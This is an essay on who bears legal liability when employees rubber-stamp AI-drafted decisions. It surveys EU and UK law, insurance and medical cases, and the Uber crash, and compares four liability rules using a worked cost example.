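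The Taskforce also considers it highly likely that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm an AI system causes while acting autonomously, unless nobody could have foreseen acts of that kind. But it says much depends on the supervision "that is exercised or should have been exercised", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. A system that acts after a sham approval seems to fall between autonomy and supervision. Judges who look at how much supervision actually took place, and not just whether someone clicked to approve, would treat the system as close to autonomous.

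English law imposes strict liability for defective products, without proof of carelessness, but most AI tools fall outside these rules. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers tangible goods, so it could apply to a scanner with AI built in, but probably not to a chatbot that a doctor consults. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing whether to extend the Act to software.

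The doctrine of *material contribution to damage* matters less when the human check was nominal. It helps a claimant when several wrongdoers together caused one harm but she cannot show that any single one made the difference. Shoosmiths repeats the Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and one by an AI system, that negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold. In an approval chain, if the developer's error was necessary for the harm and a proper review would have stopped it, each failure made the difference, so the ordinary causation test is enough.

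*Contributory negligence* reduces the damages of someone who was partly to blame for their own injury. The Taskforce's example is a driver who follows an AI-planned route knowing that it is dangerous and that a safer one exists. The reviewer, not the claimant, refused the claim, so the reviewer's carelessness does not reduce her damages. It could reduce the insurer's damages if the insurer, as deployer, sued the developer in negligence for its own losses. The developer could then argue that the insurer's staff ignored warnings or failed to step in when errors first appeared.

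### When reading a draft makes someone its publisher

In defamation law, checking an output can create liability. The Taskforce thinks a person publishes an AI-generated statement if they participated in or authorised its publication. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a business is more likely to have done so if it manually reviews the output before publication, or if it deliberately uses the AI to publish statements to the public in the course of its business.

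This gives some companies a reason not to review AI output. A news site gains little by skipping the review, because it is in the business of publishing and would probably be liable anyway. The incentive is stronger for a company that is less clearly a publisher, such as one that supplies a writing tool and could choose whether to have staff read the tool's output.

Publishers also have an incentive to review AI output. Whittaker, who served on the expert group behind the statement, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that several common defences will not be available for wholly AI-generated statements that nobody reviewed. Some of these depend on what the publisher believed. Under the Defamation Act 2013, the defence of honest opinion fails if the publisher did not hold the opinion, and the public interest defence requires a reasonable belief that publication was in the public interest.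 A person who reads an article properly can form those beliefs. An employee who approves 300 articles a day unread may make the employer a publisher without forming any belief the employer can rely on, so a nominal review could leave the employer worse off than a careful review or no review.

The Taskforce's approach to negligent misstatement also gives businesses a reason to be candid about the check. A business that presents a chatbot as speaking with its authority will probably be responsible for what the chatbot tells people. But Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that somebody who passes on output labelled as AI-generated, without any knowledge or belief about it, probably has no responsibility for its accuracy. An insurer that tells claimants "a member of our team has reviewed this decision" loses that protection.

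### What the EU will require of the person who checks

The EU's AI Act regulates oversight directly, so its requirements apply even if nobody sues. Its strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include many that screen job applicants or decide who gets public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to build a system that people can oversee effectively. The provider must supply it in a form that enables them to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. *EU AI Act human oversight* points out that a written procedure saying a person will check does not satisfy this duty, because the system has to make the check possible.

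Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A reviewer with 84 seconds and no file would meet almost none of these requirements. The fault would be the deployer's, since the Act does not fine individual reviewers for poor oversight. Reviewers' conduct may still be relevant, and IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* predicts that, after an accident, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the developer's instructions.

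These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the extensions give businesses time to apply technical standards that are still unfinished. The regulation also weakened a separate duty to educate staff about AI. Employers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy and must now support its development.

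Under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, deployers cannot take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a person to the process. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives the example of a tool that ranks job applicants, which stays high-risk even though a manager signs off on the final hire. According to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026), the draft covers only classification, and the Commission planned separate guidance on the duties that apply to high-risk systems. The consultation ran until 23 June. Even if the draft changes, Article 14 itself implies that a person with no power to overturn an output cannot provide the oversight the Act requires.

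The Act leaves practical gaps. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody says who the competent overseer should be, and that many companies will choose someone they already have. The list of high-risk uses is also narrower than people might expect. In insurance, it covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so a system that refuses claims for burst pipes would probably fall outside it.

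### When a human decision counts as automated

European data protection law already distinguishes real human decisions from nominal ones. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Where an exception applies, the person affected can usually still demand human intervention and contest the result. A deployer might hope to avoid the rule altogether by having an employee approve each decision.

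The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a version of that argument in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score, and SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The judges held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Here, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges were worried that the law would otherwise have a gap, with the lender obliged to explain a score it didn't understand and the agency that did understand it under no duty to explain.

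The ruling fits the insurance example closely if the insurer's reviewers nearly always approve what the system drafts. The system would then still be making the decision in substance, even with a person added at the end. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had reached a similar conclusion about a company's own staff, finding that humans played little more than a symbolic part in Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts.

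People can claim compensation for a breach of the Regulation from the organisation that controls the data. They must show that the breach caused them damage, which may be difficult if a careful human would also have refused them.

### The new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. The Commission dropped a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have dealt with claims based on fault.

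Claimants still have to prove a defect, damage and the link between them. The Directive helps them with presumptions, all of which the manufacturer can rebut:

| What the claimant shows | What the judge presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to | The product was defective |
| The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
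| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link, or both |

Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, the presumption about safety rules could make it important in compensation claims. If a diagnostic system gives doctors no workable way to notice and reject a wrong output, an injured patient could argue that the system breaks a mandatory safety rule and is therefore presumed to be defective.

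The Directive also prevents a manufacturer from reducing its liability to the injured person by showing that a third party's act or omission contributed to the damage, although the manufacturer may be able to recover a share from that third party under national law. A doctor who carelessly approves a defective system's diagnosis would normally be such a third party. The Directive does not help the claimant with the burst pipe, because it covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss such as an unpaid claim.

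### Doctors who denied claims in bulk

The best-known American dispute over nominal checks concerns the health insurer Cigna. In March 2023 ProPublica reported that a Cigna program checked each treatment against a list of diagnoses the company would pay for, and passed mismatches to the company's doctors for denial. Over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit." The company replied that the program was a simple sorting tool for cheap, common procedures and did not use AI. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care.

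Patients brought a class action in California against Cigna companies, not the doctors. Their insurance plans said a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims but let others proceed, because the patients had plausibly alleged that bulk sign-off did not amount to the decision the plans promised. A month earlier, a federal judge in Minnesota had allowed a contract claim against UnitedHealth on similar reasoning, since its documents said clinical staff and physicians made coverage decisions. Both judges had to assume the allegations were true, so neither ruling establishes what happened. Patients with employer-sponsored plans may recover little even if they win, because federal law generally limits them to the benefits owed and excludes damages for the consequences of a denial.

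Some states now require by statute that a clinician make the decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional, not an AI tool, to do so. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, also regulates how the decision is reviewed. The insurer's medical director must individually review each such denial using independent medical judgment, and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. A doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim would satisfy California's law in form only and would plainly violate Arizona's.

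### A human in the middle who protects the manufacturer

In most of these examples a nominal check gives the organisation little protection, but a rule in American product law has nearly the opposite effect. Manufacturers must normally warn users of a product's dangers, but under the *learned intermediary rule* the maker of a prescription drug need only adequately warn the prescribing doctor. If the doctor fails to pass the warning on, the patient's claim is against the doctor.

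The rule exists because the doctor knows both the drug and the patient, and weighs one against the other. An AI developer could similarly argue that it told a hospital's radiologists about the system's error rate and that they decided what to do about each scan.

Judges have not applied the rule where that reason is missing. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man caught polio after receiving a vaccine at a mass immunisation clinic. The vaccine was a prescription drug, but nobody at the clinic had weighed the risks for him individually, so a federal appeals court held that the manufacturer had to make sure the warning reached him. Canada's Supreme Court also limited the rule in *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), which the Taskforce cites too. A breast implant had ruptured, and the manufacturer had not told surgeons all it knew about that risk. The court held that the manufacturer could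 rely on the surgeon only if the surgeon knew roughly as much about the danger as the manufacturer did, and that it could not escape liability by speculating that the surgeon might not have passed the warning on.

Applied to AI, these cases would protect a developer that gave a capable reviewer honest information and expected the reviewer to use it. They would not protect a developer that knew the reviewers were approving everything or that never disclosed the errors its system tends to make.

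### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that people who work with automated systems can serve a similar purpose to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had limited control, and the technology's reputation is protected. One example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control room light indicated that it was closed, because the light showed only that the command to close had been sent. Public accounts nevertheless concentrated on the operators' mistakes.

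The death of Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 is a good test of the idea. An Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary, but according to the police, she had been streaming a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed the software to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software gave Vasquez no useful warning. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the staff in each car from two to one.

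The Board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, and criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and failing to guard against their complacency. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

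Elish's idea fits the criminal case well, although Vasquez was not necessarily blameless. She could see the road and had a brake pedal, so she had far more control than a claims reviewer who has no file to check. The idea fits the compensation less well, because Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, on undisclosed terms, and Vasquez could hardly have paid what such a claim was worth.

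### Who loses money and who gets the blame

The same division appears elsewhere. Mortgage companies bore the cost of robo-signing, and lawyers who file invented citations face fines and regulatory action more often than claims for compensation. NHS trusts normally pay the damages for negligence by doctors they employ, while the doctor faces the complaint and possibly a disciplinary hearing. Even so, the Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing claims and complaints, has warned ministers that doctors could become a "liability sink" for AI mistakes, as eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* reports. Public opinion gives doctors some reason to worry. In a survey of UK adults described in Bevan Brittan's *AI in healthcare*, 34% would hold the individual clinician responsible if AI missed a problem, 24% the trust or hospital, and 20% would share the responsibility.

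In theory, English law lets an employer recover its loss from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a lorry driver had reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer paid the father and then sued the son in the company's name. The House of Lords ordered the son to repay the money because he had broken a duty to his employer to drive carefully. The decision was so unpopular that insurers agreed not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded or acted wilfully. Reviewers are therefore protected more by their lack of money and insurers' restraint than by any rule that they aren't liable.

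One American jury has divided responsibility between a company that built an AI system and the person supervising it. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction, killing a bystander, Naibel Benavides Leon, and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 the jury put two-thirds of the responsibility on McGee and one-third on Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury also ordered it to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

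McGee's two-thirds share is a poor guide to how much liability an employee should bear for approving drafts at a pace set by the employer, because McGee owned the car, chose when to use Autopilot and could have kept his eyes on the road. No court seems to have divided liability yet between an employed reviewer and the organisation whose AI outputs the reviewer approved. Mondaq's *Doctors, bots and the buck* makes a similar complaint about British medicine, where doctors, trusts and manufacturers have no body of cases from which to learn what standard of care judges will expect. When employers settle quickly, as Uber did, judges also get fewer chances to decide the question.

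## Four rules for the legal effect of a sign-off

A legislature could decide what legal effect a sign-off has, instead of leaving judges to work it out from older cases. It could choose from at least four rules.

| Rule | Effect of the sign-off |
|---|---|
| A. Reviewer pays | The reviewer is liable for the harm unless they prove that they took care |
| B. No effect | The deployer answers to outsiders as if nobody had reviewed the output |
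| C. Proven review | The sign-off helps the deployer only if it proves that the reviewer had the time, information, expertise and authority to reject the output |
| D. Strict liability | The deployer or the developer pays for the harm, however good the review was |

Rule A applies the carelessness exclusion to AI, including the burden of proof on the person who signed. None of the rules would change what a deployer already owes under a contract, such as payment of a valid insurance claim. They matter for the further losses that a bad output causes.

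### A worked example

Suppose an AI system drafts 10,000 decisions and one employee reviews them for approval, which would take about 33 working days at the insurance reviewer's pace. Fifty of the drafts are harmful, and each would cost an outsider $20,000 if approved, for a total of $1,000,000. A reviewer who approves quickly might catch 13.6% of the harmful drafts, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused. The remaining harmful drafts would cost outsiders $864,000.

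The deployer could instead spend $300,000 on more time for each draft, better screens and better-trained reviewers. Suppose this programme catches 80% of the harmful drafts. The ten it misses cause $200,000 of harm, for a total cost of $500,000, which is $364,000 less than quick approval. The programme is worth buying if it catches more than 43.6% of the harmful drafts.

Only the 13.6% figure comes from an experiment, which tested a different task. The example also assumes that quick approval costs nothing and that everyone harmed sues and can prove what happened.

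### Making the reviewer pay

Under rule A, the deployer owes outsiders nothing, so if it spent $300,000 on the programme, the savings would go to other people. The reviewer would like the programme but can't introduce it, because they control neither the quota nor the screen. If everything the reviewer owns is worth $50,000, outsiders could collect at most that much of their $864,000.

The reviewer might ask for higher pay in return for the risk, which would give the deployer some reason to reduce that risk. But a reviewer with $50,000 can't lose more than that. The deployer could pay an extra $50,000 to cover the whole loss and still be $250,000 better off than if it had bought the programme.

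This would change if the law required the deployer to insure its reviewers for the full loss. The deployer would then pay for the loss indirectly, through a premium of at least $864,000 with quick approval, and would buy the programme to lower the premium.

Reviewers could also protect themselves by rejecting everything, but that would block 9,950 sound decisions along with the 50 harmful ones. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies the ways human review can fail and finds that the causes of failure are often outside the reviewer's control. It urges lawmakers to assign responsibility without making the human a scapegoat.

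### Ignoring the sign-off

Rule B puts the cost on the deployer, the party that can buy the programme. If releasing the drafts unchecked would have been careless, the deployer owes $864,000 with quick approval but spends only $500,000 in total with the programme, so it buys it. The court gives the deployer no credit for a good review, but the deployer has far fewer harmful outputs to pay for.

The rule is weaker when releasing the drafts unchecked might have been reasonable. The system in the example is wrong once in 200 decisions, and the staff it replaced may have been wrong more often. A claimant would then have to persuade the judge that running the system without a proper check was still careless. If she failed, the deployer would owe her nothing and would have no reason to buy a programme that saves $364,000.

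### Letting the deployer prove a real review

Rule C gives the deployer a defence but makes it prove the facts, which reverses the onus in non est factum. A deployer without evidence loses, so it has a reason to collect some.

The four things it must prove are close to a test in the legal literature. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) suggests that a human might legitimately be held responsible if they had the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) says that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to step in and enough control to do it. It warns that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm that they cannot prevent.

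If proof of a real review is a complete defence, a deployer that buys the programme spends $300,000 and owes no damages. It has an even stronger reason to buy than under rule B, but the ten people who are still harmed bear the $200,000 loss themselves.

A complete defence can also lead the deployer to buy a programme that costs more than the harm it prevents. If the same programme cost $800,000, it would raise the total cost to $1,000,000, but the deployer would still buy it to avoid paying $864,000 in damages. The deployer is more likely to make the opposite mistake and buy a programme that prevents too little harm. Suppose a $100,000 package of training certificates and longer time slots catches only 20% of the harmful drafts. If judges accept it as proof, the deployer saves $200,000 by choosing it over the real programme, and outsiders lose an extra $600,000.

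A milder version of the rule would avoid most of this. The deployer would still compensate everyone harmed, but proof of a real review would protect it from fines or punitive damages.

### Strict liability

If the deployer is strictly liable, it faces the same choice as under rule B, $864,000 or $500,000, and buys the programme. The claimant doesn't have to show that anyone was careless, and the deployer can't create a defence for itself. The deployer also pays for errors that no reviewer could have caught, so it has to consider them when deciding whether to use the system.

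Legislators could make the developer liable instead. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, argues that people who supervise AI products can end up shielding the companies that made them, and proposes a statute that would shift liability to the people who design, train and test the system. This would suit errors that better design can prevent. But the developer can buy only part of the programme in the example, because it can improve the screen but doesn't employ the reviewers or set their hours. A deployer with no liability could even cut the reviewers' time to save money, unless its contract with the developer forbade it.

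Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, objects that strict liability for unforeseeable risks is a tax on innovation and could stifle open-source development. Negligence protects companies that take reasonable care. In the example, that protection saves a deployer with the programme $200,000, but the ten people harmed bear the loss instead. The objection is stronger for a developer that gives its model away, because it can't raise its price to cover the risk. Making only deployers strictly liable would largely meet that concern.

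| Rule | Deployer's cost with quick approval | Deployer's cost with the programme | Does it gain by buying? | Harm that nobody compensates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Reviewer pays | $0 | $300,000 | No | $814,000 |
| B. No effect | $864,000 | $500,000 | Yes | $0 |
| C. Proven review, as a complete defence | $864,000 | $300,000 | Yes | $200,000 |
| D. Deployer strictly liable | $864,000 | $500,000 | Yes | $0 |
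| D. Developer alone strictly liable | $0 | $300,000 | No, unless the developer pays for it | $0 |

The last column assumes that the deployer makes the cheaper choice and that both the deployer and the developer can pay in full. The row for rule B also assumes that releasing the drafts unchecked would have been careless.

### If no programme catches much

Suppose the $300,000 programme catches only 20% of the harmful drafts. That leaves $800,000 of harm, so the total cost is $1,100,000. The programme isn't worth buying, because the harm without it would be $1,000,000.

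Under rule A, the reviewer could now lose everything they own over errors that hardly anyone in their position would catch. Under rule C, the deployer should fail to prove that the reviewer could have rejected the harmful drafts, so the deployer pays, as under rule B. But if judges look only at hours and training, the useless programme becomes worth buying as a legal defence.

A deployer that has to pay for the harm will look for something better than human review. Quick approval prevents only $136,000 of harm, so the deployer should drop it if it costs more than that. The deployer could demand a better model from the developer, add an automated check like Anthropic's, or keep the system away from decisions where mistakes are expensive. If none of this helps, the system is worth using only if it saves more than the $864,000 of harm it causes, or $86.40 per decision.

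### A precedent from family guarantees

English judges already apply something like rule C to people who guarantee a relative's debts. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), the House of Lords decided eight appeals together. In seven of them, a wife had charged her share of the family home to secure the debts of her husband or his company, and the lender wanted to enforce the charge. The wives said their husbands had misled or improperly pressured them.

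Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the judges supported, reasoned that a husband might do this without the bank's knowledge. A bank must therefore take precautions whenever the guarantor's relationship with the debtor is not commercial, including when a wife guarantees her husband's debts. If it doesn't, the law treats it as knowing about any undue influence or misrepresentation by the debtor, and it may lose its security.

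The bank can protect itself by following set steps. It must write to the wife directly, explain why it wants her to see a solicitor, and ask her to choose one. It must send the solicitor the financial facts, including how much the husband already owes and the terms of the new loan. The solicitor must meet her without her husband, explain in plain language that she could lose her home, and tell her that the decision is "hers and hers alone". The bank then needs written confirmation from the solicitor, who should refuse to give it if the bank withholds information.

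These steps provide much of what rule C requires by giving the wife information, someone with expertise to explain it, and a real opportunity to refuse. The bank can normally rely on the solicitor's confirmation even if the advice was poor, but it proceeds at its own risk if it knows, or ought to have realised, that she did not get proper advice. Similarly, a deployer whose own logs show 84 seconds for each decision ought to realise that its reviewers may not have properly understood what they approved.

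The precedent protects the person who signed, while rule C is meant to protect someone harmed by what another person signed. The solicitor also works for the wife, not the bank, whereas the reviewer works for the deployer. If the advice is bad, the wife can sue the solicitor, who in England must carry insurance. A claimant who loses to a deployer's defence under rule C may have nobody to sue except a reviewer with $50,000. These differences are reasons to demand stronger proof from a deployer than the House of Lords demanded from banks.

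### Whether the steps become a ritual

Banks had already turned steps like these into a ritual once. In *Barclays Bank v O'Brien*, the same court had said that banks should meet the wife privately, warn her and urge her to take legal advice. Banks preferred asking solicitors for certificates to holding the meetings. By 2001 the wives' lawyers were calling the system a charade. Mrs Wallace said she had spent three or four minutes at most with a solicitor acting for the bank, and had signed where he told her to. In Mrs Harris's case, the bank asked her husband's solicitors to confirm that she had received independent advice. Their reply didn't confirm it, and the bank took about nine months to notice. The judges let both women's cases go to trial.

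Lord Hobhouse said that the law had adopted a fiction to accommodate lenders. He quoted another judge's complaint that banks could assume a wife had received adequate advice, an assumption "which the bank almost always knows to be false". The new steps were meant to ensure that wives actually received adequate advice, and Lord Clyde warned banks not to perform them blindly. But a bank still has to prove only that it took the steps, and doesn't have to prove that the wife understood the risk.

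Researchers have made the same criticism of human review of AI, calling it "procedural theater", according to a Social Science Research Council overview of American legislation. If rule C required only a quota, a training record and a screen design, deployers would soon learn to produce the right documents.

Deployers can, however, measure whether their review works by planting known errors, a test that banks could not have run with dishonest husbands. If reviewers catch 80 out of 100 errors, the true rate is probably between about 71% and 87%, and reviewers who click through quickly would almost never score that well. Someone independent should choose the errors, because a deployer could plant easy ones. The planted errors should also resemble the one that caused the harm. Comprehension audits could test whether reviewers understood what they approved.

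### Defining the reviewer's job

Crootof and colleagues think lawmakers often put a human into an automated process without deciding what the human is for. They list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, slowing the process down, explaining a decision to the person affected, and preserving a job. Some people have no useful power and are there to absorb blame. A person who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while a person who only explains a decision needs to understand it but doesn't need the power to change it.

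They recommend that regulators state the role or require designers and deployers to state it. A company that defines the role well and defends its choice could receive less scrutiny, while one that refuses to define it or misdescribes it could face fines or a presumption of bad faith in court. A stated role would help judges apply rule C, because they could compare the job's conditions with its stated purpose.

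The obvious objection, as the paper acknowledges, is that companies won't admit they have hired someone to take the blame. Even if a deployer truthfully said that its reviewer only checks names, the ten or forty people harmed by bad decisions would get no compensation unless some other rule made the deployer pay.

They also want regulators to look at the whole system, not only the person. Their best example is American railway regulation, which requires designers of automatic train controls to give operators adequate warning before they must act. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so they can compare these with later experience. Under a similar rule, a deployer that expected its reviewers to catch 80% of errors would have to write that down, then check whether they did. But Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that such detailed regulation is expensive and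 may be less justified when lives are not at stake.

### Duties for deployers and developers

Htin, a lawyer who works on AI safety and governance, would keep negligence but define more precisely what care requires. Htin starts with Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a party is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. In the worked example, a programme that costs $300,000 prevents an expected $664,000 of harm, so a deployer that doesn't buy it is negligent.

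The formula gives a worse result when nobody can check the output. If a hospital uses AI because it finds patterns in scans that people can't see, verifying its output would take a doctor almost infinite effort. No amount of harm would then make the doctor negligent, and the patient might get no compensation.

Htin would therefore give deployers a duty to design the reviewer's job around what people can do. For example, a judge might have to write down their reasoning before seeing a risk score, and staff would practise handling system failures. When an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume that the developer was negligent unless it followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Deployers and developers would both have to monitor systems after release, and deployers would report serious failures and near-misses to a central database.

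These duties fit the worked example well, because each falls on a party that can carry it out. The developer's defence is the weak point, because Htin would accept compliance with any widely recognised standard as initial evidence of reasonable care. A developer could meet such a standard in full and still sell a screen on which nobody can spot an error, much as a bank could once file a solicitor's certificate for a wife who had received no advice. Htin also argues that building an understandable system costs the developer less than oversight costs all its customers, but offers no figures. If this claim is wrong for a particular system, the developer isn't the least-cost avoider.

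### A promise to pay as proof

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, doubts that outsiders can judge human oversight from procedures. They can see that a company appointed and trained someone, but not whether that person still notices errors. In a study he cites, 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

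His alternative is for companies to promise clients a payment whenever a harmful output gets past their reviewers. Suppose two companies each promise $20,000 per output. Over 10,000 decisions, the company with the real programme expects to pay $200,000, or $500,000 including the cost of the programme. The company that approves quickly expects to pay $864,000. If clients will pay an extra $600,000 for the promise, only the first company gains by making it. The promise is therefore evidence of good review, even though nearly all of the two companies' outputs look the same.

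Bauer discloses a commercial interest in this subject. He founded and runs Aegis Compliance and Strategies, which advises companies on compliance, and he wrote and published a book for practitioners that draws on the same research. His results come from mathematical models with illustrative figures, not from observing companies that made such promises.

The models also show where the idea fails. If clients can prove only half of the harmful errors, the two companies' total costs become $400,000 and $432,000, leaving little room for a price that separates them. To compensate clients fully on average, the company would have to promise $40,000 per proven error. In general, a loss *v* that clients can prove with probability *θ* requires a promise of *v*/*θ*. Judges may refuse to enforce a payment larger than the loss. In England, the payment must not be out of all proportion to a legitimate interest,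 and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human skill as such an interest. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, adds that the promise carries no information where the state pays instead of the company, as in German child protection.

The promise is also worth only what clients can collect. A reviewer with $50,000 could not make it credibly, and a small company might need insurance. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, calculates how much that insurance helps clients to tell good reviewers from bad ones. In his model, the range of contract sizes over which one promise can do this is proportional to at most

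*W* + (1 + *λ*)*qK*,

where *W* is the company's own capital, *K* is the amount the insurer can cover, *λ* is the insurer's mark-up and *q* is the chance that its audit reveals how good the reviewers are. If the insurer never looks, *q* is zero and its money adds nothing to the range. So someone still has to inspect the review.

Another problem is that the people harmed are often not the clients. A hospital can choose a radiology company that makes a generous promise, but a patient in an emergency can't compare promises, and a job applicant doesn't choose the employer's software. A legislature could require companies to make the promise to everyone affected, but then it would no longer distinguish good companies from bad ones. For the people harmed, the result would be much like strict liability.

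### What reviewers should still answer for

Under rules B, C and D, outsiders would normally look to an organisation for payment, but reviewers may still need to answer for some failures. Once the deployer has bought the programme, a reviewer who stops opening the files could cut the catch rate from 80% back to 13.6% and cause another $664,000 of harm. The deployer can't watch every decision, and it has already taken the step the law was meant to encourage.

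The case for personal liability is strongest when a reviewer falsely records a check. The deployer relies on those records to decide whether the review is working, and under rule C a judge would rely on them too. A false entry can defeat a genuine claim, and telling the truth requires no expertise or extra time. English insurers drew a similar line between careless and wilful employees after *Lister v Romford Ice*. But if the deployer demanded the entry at a pace that made a truthful one impossible, it knew as much as the reviewer did and has no fair complaint, although an outsider misled by the entry still has one.

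There is also a case for holding reviewers liable if they could have refused to sign off and didn't bother. A surveyor with an hour, the whole file and the authority to send the draft back, for example, has everything that Crootof and colleagues think a responsible person needs. But whoever accuses the reviewer should bear the burden of proof, since careful people also miss errors. The deployer should compensate the outsider first and then seek a limited contribution from the reviewer, so that the outsider's compensation doesn't depend on the reviewer's savings.

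Reviewers should not be personally liable for honest mistakes. Htin's database of failures and near-misses would depend partly on reviewers admitting what they missed, and few would if each admission could cost them $20,000. A deployer can still retrain or move a reviewer who keeps missing planted errors before anyone outside the company is harmed.
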